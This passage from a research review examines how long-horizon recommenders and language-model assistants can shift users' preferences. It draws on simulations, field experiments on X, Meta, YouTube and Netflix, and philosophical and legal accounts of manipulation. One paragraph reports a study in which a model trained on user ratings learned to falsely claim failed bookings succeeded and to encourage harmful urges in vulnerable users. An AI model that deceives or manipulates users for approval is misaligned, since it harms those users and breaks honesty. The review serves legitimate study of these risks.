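| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, but the items its users ended up picking were, on average, worthless by their original preferences. It drove most of them towards the same small range of tastes. The next-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss the authors describe as slight.

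### Where the penalty is weakest

A site can observe what users pick but can't observe their preferences directly. If a viewer starts picking more cooking clips, they may like cooking more or may have tired of everything else, and a network could predict the picks perfectly while still estimating the preferences incorrectly. In the simulation, the estimates stayed fairly accurate when the assumed choice rule was somewhat wrong. With real users, nobody could check the estimated preferences directly.

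Errors also tend to matter most for the recommenders that change users most, because these recommenders produce histories unlike the network's training data. The network estimated that the unpenalized long-horizon recommender would score 1.28 by users' initial preferences, but the true score was −0.08. By their natural preferences, the estimate was 2.05 and the true score was −1.09. The network still ranked this recommender below the penalized one, so its estimates could have helped a designer choose between them, but they made the worse one look much less harmful than it was.

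Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users. The experiment therefore tests the remedy but provides little evidence about how common the problem is.

Using initial preferences as the reference discourages every change, including changes the user would welcome. Dean and Morgenstern's goal of keeping tastes where they started has the same drawback. The table shows a slight sign of this, as the penalized long-horizon recommender's items suited its users' old tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). In the 2024 paper's example, if Bob had already believed in conspiracy theories at the start, the recommender would keep showing them to him forever.

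A random recommender is not neutral either. If 60% of a site's videos are celebrity gossip, a random feed is mostly gossip, and the "natural" preferences reflect what producers chose to upload. Averages can also mislead. In the earlier two-clip example with the squared rule, each viewer ends up strongly favouring one clip or the other. For new viewers, these outcomes average to an even split, and the penalty would treat that split as natural for each of them, even though hardly any would stay at it.

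In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for serving users whose preferences change. Each objective either permitted influence that seemed undesirable or was so cautious that the best policy was often to do nothing. They doubt that any single definition of the best behaviour will work in every case.

### Long-horizon recommenders in use

Outside simulation, there is still no clear public demonstration that a recommender learned to change people's lasting tastes because the change raised its reward. But companies run recommenders that optimize for results beyond the next click, and some of these have increased engagement in live tests.

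*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Pinterest, describes a reinforcement-learning recommender that maximizes reward over a whole session. In a randomized test on a video platform, it increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81% compared with a standard recommender. Its training gave it little incentive to change users' lasting tastes. The training simulator represents each user by a summary of their interests and a record of recent recommendations and responses, and only the record changes during a session. Training counts only the rewards received before the user leaves, so the recommender gets no reward for changing a user's tastes in a way that would increase their viewing the following week.

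Other projects try to influence behaviour over longer periods. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a recommender trained to encourage people to return to items they had saved. In a two-month live test at Pinterest, with around 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited items rose by about 1% to 1.4%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) uses signals from users' later behaviour, including "rabbit hole" engagement, as a substitute for long-term retention, which is slow and difficult to measure. It reports higher engagement and retention in long live tests.

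Some designers want recommendations to change behaviour over time. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) discusses a method based on the hypothesis that recommendations improve long-term satisfaction by helping users form "item-level listening habits". The method predicts how strong a user's future habit with an item will be and factors this into its recommendations. Forming habits is therefore part of the objective, even if a listener is glad to return to a podcast every week.

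These results measure clicks, viewing and return visits. A recommender can increase all of them by finding items that suit people's existing tastes, without changing those tastes.

### Language-model assistants

Assistants based on large language models can influence people through how they word an answer as well as which items they choose. Training these assistants on users' ratings gives them an incentive to please users, similar to that of a recommender trained on engagement.

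Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, a booking tool failed and users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described harmful urges, and some gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from hints in their background and encouraged them, while treating the others appropriately. Additional safety training and filtering helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

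Experiments with real people support parts of this account. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people preferred assistants that validated them unconditionally, and this preference could reward developers for building them. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to a flattering assistant over three weeks. They became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. The researchers set the assistant's behavior, so the study shows an effect on users but not that an assistant learned to produce it.

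A single conversation with an AI can also affect whether people choose an AI the next time. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect held regardless of which partner they had first wanted. Because assignment was random, existing preferences cannot explain the difference.

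Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI. Among 981 participants who used ChatGPT daily, the share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Participants could choose both. The study had no group without AI, but the researchers assigned conversation topics at random. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned non-personal ones. The study measured stated preferences rather than whom people turned to, and the analysis excluded more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled.

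The clearest results outside simulation concern influence that designers ask for. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which one book in five was secretly sponsored.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| High placement in search results | 22.4% |
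| First place in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Placement made little difference, while persuasion nearly tripled the rate compared with search. Participants whom the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the other groups to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. But each person made only one choice, so the experiment doesn't show a lasting change in what they like to read.

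Conversation does not always change behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and the rest decided without a discussion. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money.

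## What field experiments have found

Suppose a site shows a viewer many more cooking clips for a month and then stops, and a month later the viewer still picks more cooking clips than before the change. The viewer's tastes may have changed, as the menu-and-memory model assumes. But the same thing could happen with unchanged tastes if the site still recommends more cooking clips based on the viewer's extra picks, or if the viewer followed several cooking channels during the month and still gets their new clips.

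Viewing records alone cannot separate these explanations. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) represents a recommender as a causal graph that includes each user's recommendations, feedback, past interactions and true preference, along with the histories of all other users. The site uses past picks to choose later recommendations, so one pick can influence the next through those recommendations as well as through the user's tastes.

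A two-stage experiment could separate the explanations. In the first stage, the site randomly chooses which users get extra cooking clips. When the extra clips stop, it randomly divides each group among three conditions.

| What users see in the second stage | What could explain a remaining difference between the groups |
|---|---|
| The same randomly chosen menus for everyone | Changed tastes |
| Those menus plus new clips from channels the user follows | Changed tastes or followed channels |
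| The site's usual menus | Changed tastes, followed channels or what the site learned |

Comparing the rows would show how much each explanation contributes. The main recent experiments cover only parts of this design. Several measure political attitudes with surveys, which don't rely on choices from the site's menus, but an attitude to gun control is different from a taste for certain clips.

### Switching X's feed on and off

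In 2023, users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 3,759 had previously used the algorithmic feed, the default, and 1,206 had used the chronological one.

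The table gives the effect of switching feeds, in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
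| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist's account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All the effects of switching on except the last are statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the effects of switching off is. The estimates for switching on are imprecise; for policy priorities, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. On an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while the estimate for switching off was 0.02. The estimate for switching off comes from a group three times as large and is precise enough to rule out an effect equal and opposite to that of switching on.

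Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with, their wellbeing or their affective polarization (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other). The effects on opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

The researchers also used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each feed for some participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts from news organizations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one.

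Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, some users followed them, and the activists' posts would then appear in those users' chronological feeds too. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for those who switched to the algorithm.

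However, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim that people keep following the accounts rests on users who had the algorithm before the study and did not change whom they followed after switching it off. These people may have differed from users who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, but acknowledge that unmeasured ones, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the asymmetry.

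The result supports the general idea in the menu-and-memory model that a period of exposure can have effects that outlast it. In the model, irreversible effects come from picks that stay in the user's memory, whereas the proposed cause on X is a list of followed accounts, which a user can edit in a few minutes. The experiment also varied which posts people saw, but only picks change preferences in the model. It therefore cannot show whether opinions moved because people chose to engage with certain posts or simply because they saw them.

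### The earlier experiments at Meta

By contrast, the best-known earlier experiment detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election, and published the results under the title *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* The study covered 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users between October and December, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The switch did have other large effects, as people on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content.

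This result is compatible with the one from X, because the Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off. Its participants had already used algorithmic feeds, and they kept the friends and pages they had accumulated. If the algorithm has most of its lasting influence when people first use it, removing it later will not reveal that influence. Users on X whose algorithm was switched off also showed no effect.

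Studies in which people left Facebook altogether give some support to this explanation, since leaving also removes posts from followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In a 2020 experiment, deactivation reduced net votes for Trump, but the effect did not reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

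The platforms may also differ. X's algorithm promoted conservative content to users of both parties in 2023, and Meta's algorithms in 2020 may have had no such slant. An experiment that switched the algorithm on for Meta users who had never had it would help settle the question, but few such users exist.

Affective polarization did not change in the X experiment, but it can respond to the order of posts, depending on what the ranking algorithm promotes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a field experiment that compared five alternative ranking algorithms with the platforms' own, using 9,386 social media users recruited between July and October 2024. Four of the five were designed to reduce polarization. The experiment found statistically significant effects on polarization, on users' positive experiences and on the time they spent active on the platform.

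All of these experiments compare individuals who use the same platform at the same time. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this leaves out a second effect, in which people who post learn from the ranking which messages spread and so gradually change what is available to everyone. Such comparisons would mostly miss this change, because both groups of users choose from the same altered supply. The menu-and-memory model also leaves it out, since its stock of n items never changes.

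### A campaign that taught the recommender

The sleep campaign that Luo, Yao and Zhang studied shows how an effect can last because the site has learned something. The campaign ran on a Chinese short-video platform for about a week in the spring of 2022. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users who were eligible for the boosted reminder videos (the treatment group) and 100,000 who were not (the control group). The boost stopped for each user as soon as one reminder appeared, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user receives in a day. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

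Late-night use, which the campaign was meant to reduce, was still 3.6% higher in the treatment group than in the control group eight weeks after the campaign. Total use was 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, after which the researchers could no longer detect a difference. They found no effect on people who never opened the app late at night, or on live-stream viewing, which the campaign did not boost.

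To find out whether the platform or its users had changed, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

share of videos played = share of videos recommended × rate at which users play what the site recommends

The mix of recommendations changed, and categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain most. This suggests that the recommender had updated its model of these users. However, users also became more likely to play what they were shown in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better choices of videos within each category, because the increase did not depend on how closely a category was related to celebrities. They cannot fully rule out that the campaign strengthened users' attachment to the platform.

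Some details fit their explanation less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity entertainment in recommendations rose by only 0.6% relative to the control group, while the share of games rose by 3.9%. The researchers also argue that the recommender learned most about users it had previously shown a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between these groups are not statistically significant.

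If the explanation is right, the site is a bandit learner that had rarely shown a certain kind of video, and the campaign made it show more of them. An observer who saw only which videos users picked could easily mistake the result for preference drift.

### Changing the record but not the viewer

Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) tested the influence of YouTube's viewing records more directly in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. They recruited 2,142 frequent users and gave them a browser extension. For some participants, the extension played news videos every ten minutes in a hidden tab. YouTube recorded these as views, although the participants had not watched them. Others saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a control group saw no change. The analysis covers the 1,188 people who used YouTube enough during the study.

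The table shows news as a percentage of all videos for the group with the hidden tab.

| | Week before | Two treatment weeks | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

The banner, which appealed to viewers directly, had no detectable effect on viewing. Altering the record did change viewing, and part of that effect lasted after the treatment ended.

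The figures for the final week suggest that the lasting part of the effect came mainly from YouTube's records. Before the treatment, the share of news people watched was 0.57 times the share YouTube recommended, and in the week after the treatment it was 0.46 times. If people had acquired a taste for news, this ratio should have stayed above its starting level. It exceeded 1 during the treatment weeks, which the change in recommendations alone does not explain. These are simple averages, so they give only a rough indication.

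A survey at the end of the treatment found no effects on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs, polarization or support for democratic norms. Yu and colleagues also compared each day's figures with the previous day's. One additional percentage point of news in the recommendations predicted 0.16 points more news viewing the next day, while an additional point of viewing predicted only 0.02 points more news in the next day's recommendations. This comparison, unlike the main one, is not based on random assignment.

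YouTube's record of what a user has watched can also lose its influence quickly. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, trained automated accounts on the histories of real users. Some bots then kept copying a user's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. In the 2023 version of the paper, the recommendations led to less partisan viewing, on average, than the users' own choices did. When a bot with a history of extreme videos switched to moderate ones, YouTube soon stopped recommending extreme content. Bots have no tastes, so this change came entirely from YouTube's system discounting old history. In the menu model, the discount factor γ describes how the user forgets, but an estimate of γ from ordinary YouTube data could easily confuse the user's forgetting with the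 system's discounting.

### Picking from menus of four

The closest experimental counterpart to the model's menus comes from *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, for which Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube. In three of their four experiments, each with about 2,500 participants, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next one from a menu of four, up to four times. A "balanced" recommender offered two videos from each side of the debate, while a "slanted" one offered three from the same side as the one just watched and one from the other. Participants with liberal or conservative views on the issue always started with a video from their own side.

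The menus affected what people picked. The slanted recommender raised the share of videos they chose from their own political side by an average of 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives.

The slanted menus could explain this without any change in taste. Someone picking at random from them would have a 75% chance of choosing a video from the same side as the first video at the first choice. Because each menu follows the side of the latest pick, that chance then falls to 62.5%, 56.3% and 53.1% over the next three choices. The average over the four picks is 61.7%, about 12 points above the 50% under balanced menus.

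Participants chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than random picking would predict. In the menu model, choosing own-side videos 55% of the time from a balanced menu means that those videos score about 1.2 times as high as the others. Individuals may differ a lot from this average. The ratio may also understate people's preferences, because a separate test showed that participants could not always tell a video's side from its thumbnail.

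The effects on attitudes were very small. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The slanted recommender had a significant effect on attitudes in only one of the three experiments, where it made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05. For moderates, the randomly assigned first video affected attitudes more than the recommender did.

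The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by showing people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or did not. It also found no substantial effect on attitudes. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total. Liu, Hu and colleagues conclude that their evidence does not fit the popular account of mass radicalization, but they do not rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

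The menu-and-memory model could produce the same null result. A viewing session lasted 23 minutes on average and included at most four choices. If a user weights 1,000 past picks equally, four more can change an item's share of memory by at most 0.4 percentage points. If each new pick instead discounts the older ones by a factor of 0.95, four picks could replace about 19% of memory. The experiments are therefore some evidence against rapid drift in political attitudes, but they provide little evidence about slow drift.

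### Prominence on Netflix and variety on Spotify

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) describes another large experiment, which tested the immediate effect of prominent placement on Netflix. It ran for five weeks with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix made one category of titles, such as unscripted shows, more prominent on the homepage and replaced some recommendations for other titles.

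The researchers, most of whom worked for Netflix, used the results to check a statistical model of viewers' choices. They looked at how much viewing moved to other titles when a title became less prominent, and how much Netflix lost altogether. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results.

According to the model, recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they watch it. The researchers also compared users who were recommended a title with average users who were not. About 51% of the gap in their chance of watching existed before any recommendation, because Netflix recommends titles to people who already tend to like them. Another 42% came from these people's stronger response to the recommendation, and only 7% from the effect a recommendation has on an average user.

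The researchers also simulated replacing Netflix's current recommender with simpler ones. Matrix factorization, which Netflix used about ten years earlier, would reduce engagement by 4%, recommending the most popular titles to everyone by 12%, and random recommendations by 16%. The first two would also concentrate viewing on fewer titles, while random recommendations would make it only slightly more varied.

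These results strongly support the model's assumption that a recommender influences picks without fully controlling them. They do not show whether tastes changed. To find out, Netflix would have had to return everyone to the same kind of homepage after the five weeks and check whether the groups still chose differently.

On Spotify, personalization has involved a trade-off between engagement and variety. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes an experiment with a shelf of recommended podcasts in a fixed place on the app's home screen. Personalizing the shelf increased listening but made each user's podcasts less varied. *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (2021) includes research on music at Spotify that compared four kinds of recommender designed to satisfy listeners. The more complex models increased satisfaction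 but reduced diversity, so the researchers examined ways to make diversity an explicit goal. As with Netflix, a narrower selection can reduce the variety of what people listen to even if their tastes stay the same.

### Estimating the model on real users

Lankireddy and colleagues explain that researchers who model changing preferences either borrow a rule from earlier work, for example in psychology or opinion dynamics, or learn one from data. Agarwal and Brown instead proved results for broad classes of rules. Nobody appears to have published estimates of their model's parameters for real users, including its score floor and discount factor.

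The Netflix model comes closest. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted it to about 2 million US users and 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025. It assigns each title j a utility uⱼ for a given user and day, and the chance that the user watches title j is

exp(uⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(uᵢ))

where the sum runs over the whole catalogue and the 1 stands for watching nothing. This is the menu model's rule, with exp(u) as the score. The utility has two parts, one that depends on the user's viewing history and a bonus for titles that Netflix recommends.

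There are three important differences from the menu model:

- Users can search for any title or watch nothing, so the homepage doesn't limit them to k items.
- A neural network learns how much weight to give each title in the viewing history and how the history affects tastes. The history therefore doesn't have to act through a list of shares with a fixed discount factor.
- All users share the same rule and differ only in their histories, whereas Agarwal and Brown allow a different preference model for each user.

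The more serious problem is that Zielnicki and colleagues' experiment tests the model's predictions about prominence, but not whether watching a title changes what the same person wants later. Someone who watched three crime dramas may choose a fourth because the first three created a taste for them, or because they always liked them. The researchers say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these two possibilities.

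A proper estimate would need records over a long period of complete, randomly varied menus, including the items that users passed over. The Netflix model counts at most one title per day, so 35 days provide at most 35 new picks per user. At the end of that period, the first of these would still have about 17% of its original weight with a discount factor of 0.95, and its full weight if all picks counted equally. It would be very difficult to distinguish these two kinds of weighting for one person from so few picks. Researchers could pool millions of users, but only by assuming that they all forget at the same rate or by modelling how the rates vary.

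## When shaping preferences wrongs the user, and what the law requires

The menu-and-memory model contains no measure of the user's welfare. The user's picks depend only on the ratios between scores, so a viewer who loves all five clips behaves like one who finds all five dull. The model's user must also pick something every round, whereas a bored viewer on a real site can close the app. The results on steering therefore show what a platform could do to a user, but not whether the user is worse off or has grounds for complaint.

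### Engagement and welfare

Even a platform that wanted only to make its users happy could misjudge how well it was doing. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with two conflicting sets of preferences. An impulsive "system 1" reacts to each item. With probability p, the item appeals to system 1 and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, a far-sighted "system 2" decides whether to stay. They treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

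After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. While it does, an item is worth v on average, and every item costs W, the value of whatever the user could be doing instead. If the user opens the app at all, the expected results are

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p · W/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items that system 2 wanted. The second covers the items the user watched only because system 1 kept going. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

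| Content | p | q | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| More compulsive | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more compulsive | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| As compulsive as the user will bear | 0.833 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Better, not more compulsive | 0 | 0.933 | 15 | 7.5 |

If p rises any further, system 2's expected utility from opening the app becomes negative, and the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the content that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with a utility of zero. The last two rows have the same average session length, so a platform could not distinguish a worthless service from a good one by that average alone.

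In this model, a moderate amount of compulsive content can raise the user's utility if the content is also more enjoyable. The researchers suggest that platforms use satisfaction surveys to check whether users with longer sessions are happier, and watch whether people return less often as their sessions get longer. Suggesting a break is also informative, because it has little effect on someone who wants to continue but lets someone who is merely hooked leave.

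In an extension of the model to menus, the user scans the options in random order and takes the first one that appeals to system 1. If each option has a 20% chance of doing so, the user picks impulsively 36% of the time from a menu of two, 67% from a menu of five and 89% from a menu of ten. A larger menu reduces the platform's control over the pick, but in this model it can also reduce that of the user's far-sighted side.

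Kleinberg and colleagues' model includes a measure of welfare but keeps both sets of preferences fixed. Agarwal and Brown's model lets preferences drift but has no measure of welfare. Neither model covers a user whose far-sighted preferences have changed.

### What could be wrong with 94%

Suppose a viewer used to divide their picks among cooking, stunts, news and motorcycles. After two years on a site, they pick clips about restoring motorcycles 94% of the time, the same share a viewer could settle at in the earlier two-clip example. They enjoy the clips and have not complained. Whether the site has wronged them depends on which account of wrongful preference shaping is correct.

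Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. If the site had learned that this viewer watches anything with an engine when tired, and saved such clips for midnight, its conduct would fit the definition well. Manipulation is much harder to find if the viewer looked over five clips each time and chose the one they liked best, even though the record of picks would be the same.

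The definition is hard to apply when the influence lies in the sequence of menus. In the earlier example, where the site steered a forgetful viewer to news, the viewer could deliberate about every clip but never about the habit of watching news. I would count this as covert if the site was trying to create that habit and hid this from the viewer.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people who stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. They form without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate decision to want less. On this account, the motorcycle viewer has a complaint if the site stopped showing cooking and news and the viewer lost interest in them as a result. But in the two-clip example, every menu included both clips and the viewer still reached 94%, so only the picks had narrowed.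 Real viewers can also usually search for missing clips, which makes their position less like the fox's.

Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. Someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the city will go on preferring it when the country is available again, whereas an adaptive preference should fade once the missing option returns. A recommender could test for this by putting cooking back in the menus and waiting, but slow memory could give the same result as learning. A viewer who weights all past picks equally would take a long time to return to cooking even if the original change had taught them nothing about it.

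On a third account, whether the site wrongs the viewer depends on whether the viewer can still change their tastes. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), includes among a citizen's basic moral powers the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. A taste for motorcycles is a small part of such a conception, but the same concern applies. At 50 picks a day, two years produce 36,500 picks. If all picks have equal weight, the viewer would need 32,120 consecutive picks of other subjects, or about 21 months of viewing, to bring motorcycles below half of memory. With a discount factor of 0.95, it would take less than a day. This account's verdict therefore depends on the discount factor, which nobody has measured for real viewers.

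Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) supports a complaint that does not depend on the 94%. Pettit defines domination as being subject to someone else's power to interfere arbitrarily in one's choices, even if they never use it. A site that could have narrowed the viewer's tastes but kept them varied would have had the same power over the viewer. Agarwal and Brown point out that a recommender cannot "manipulate" a user into just any preferences, because many sets of scores may be unreachable. That limit comes from the user's psychology, though, and the user still has no say in what the site does within it. The complaint is weaker if the viewer can easily move to another site, and stronger if moving would mean losing years of followed channels.

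These accounts call for different remedies. Someone worried about manipulation would want the site to disclose its methods or stop using some of them, and someone worried about adaptive preferences would want wider menus. Protecting users' ability to revise their tastes would require a quick way to return to earlier ones, and preventing domination would require giving users control over the ranking and a way to contest it.

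### Replies

Defenders of recommenders can point out that parents, schools, libraries and television schedules have always shaped taste, and that nobody can choose all their influences in advance. This shows that influencing preferences isn't always wrong, but it is a weaker reply to a complaint about influence that adjusts to each person and that the person can't see. Everyone in a town used to get the same television schedule and could discuss what was missing from it. But the two-clip example still produced 94% with no personalization, secrecy or goal, so a narrow taste is not enough to show that a user was wronged.

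The viewer may also be glad of the change. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) proposes that a desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. One could apply this test by showing the viewer a history of their menus and the reasons for them. A viewer who learns that motorcycles kept appearing because tool manufacturers paid well might object, or might not mind and keep watching. But two years of these menus may also have changed what the viewer is willing to approve of.

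Surveys can reveal some of these objections. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss asking people how much time they want to spend on a platform and comparing the answer with how much they actually spend. They warn against minimizing the difference, since someone who never visits spends no unwanted time there. Such a survey also measures respondents' present wishes, so it may miss a change that they have come to like.

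A rule requiring diversity doesn't avoid the problem, because it also steers users. The entropy constraint in Agarwal and Brown's first paper applies regardless of what the user would prefer. Suppose a regulator required each person's picks to be at least as varied, by entropy, as an equal split among five of a site's ten genres. No genre could then make up more than about 58% of a person's picks. To comply, the site would have to steer our viewer away from motorcycles, and do the same to someone who had loved nothing else since childhood. Requiring variety only in the menus would intrude less, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a genre.

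### Which self should judge

We can call the change a harm only if we have something to compare it with. Suppose the viewer originally got 5 units of enjoyment from a motorcycle clip and 6 from any other. Two years later, the viewer gets 8 from a motorcycle clip and 3 from any other. The table gives the value of 100 picks, where varied viewing means 25 motorcycle clips and 75 others.

| Judged by | Varied viewing | 94% motorcycles |
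|---|---|---|
| Earlier tastes | 575 | 506 |
| Later tastes | 425 | 770 |

The viewer has lost 69 units judged by their earlier tastes but gained 345 judged by their later ones, and a regulator who restored the old pattern would take that gain away. The obvious reason to use the earlier tastes is that only they were formed before the site had any influence. But judging by them alone would also condemn learning to enjoy opera. Judging by the later tastes alone would make any change acceptable if it went far enough to make the person like the result.

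In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people facing such choices weigh the values of their past, present and future selves. Carroll and colleagues' penalized recommender did something similar, giving equal weight to three sets of preferences. In the table, varied viewing ranks first only if the earlier tastes get more than five sixths of the weight. Someone still has to choose the weights, and adding the weighted scores assumes that a unit of enjoyment means the same to both selves.

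A third candidate is the person the viewer would have become without the site's influence, but that person may not exist. Without a recommender, the viewer would still have found clips through a chronological list, a search box or friends, and each would have shaped their tastes differently. Specifying a neutral menu doesn't settle who the viewer would have become either. In the two-clip example, the menu was fixed but chance decided between 94% and 6%, so there were two answers to what this viewer would have liked.

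A rule about a site's methods or a user's ability to opt out partly avoids this problem. A court can decide whether a site deceived a viewer, or whether the viewer could switch off the ranking, without deciding how many motorcycle clips the viewer should watch.

### Rules on history-based feeds

Most of the relevant laws take this approach. They differ in whether users can get recommendations that don't depend on their past behaviour and whether they can make the platform forget that behaviour.

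| Rule | Status in December 2026 | A way out of the loop? | Clears the platform's record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 | Applies | Yes, on very large platforms | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Applies | Only if the platform adopts one to reduce a risk | Only if the platform adopts this to reduce a risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Applies | No, it bans certain manipulative systems | No |
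| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposal | Partly, through off switches for features such as autoplay | No |
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Rules due on 25 January 2027, with a court challenge pending | Yes, by default for minors | No |
| California, SB 976 | Court challenge continues after a judge refused to block the feed rules | Yes, by default for minors | No |

None of these rules gives a user the right to have a changed taste undone.

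### The Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ranking options, users must be able to change their choice at any time, directly from the part of the interface that shows the ranked content.

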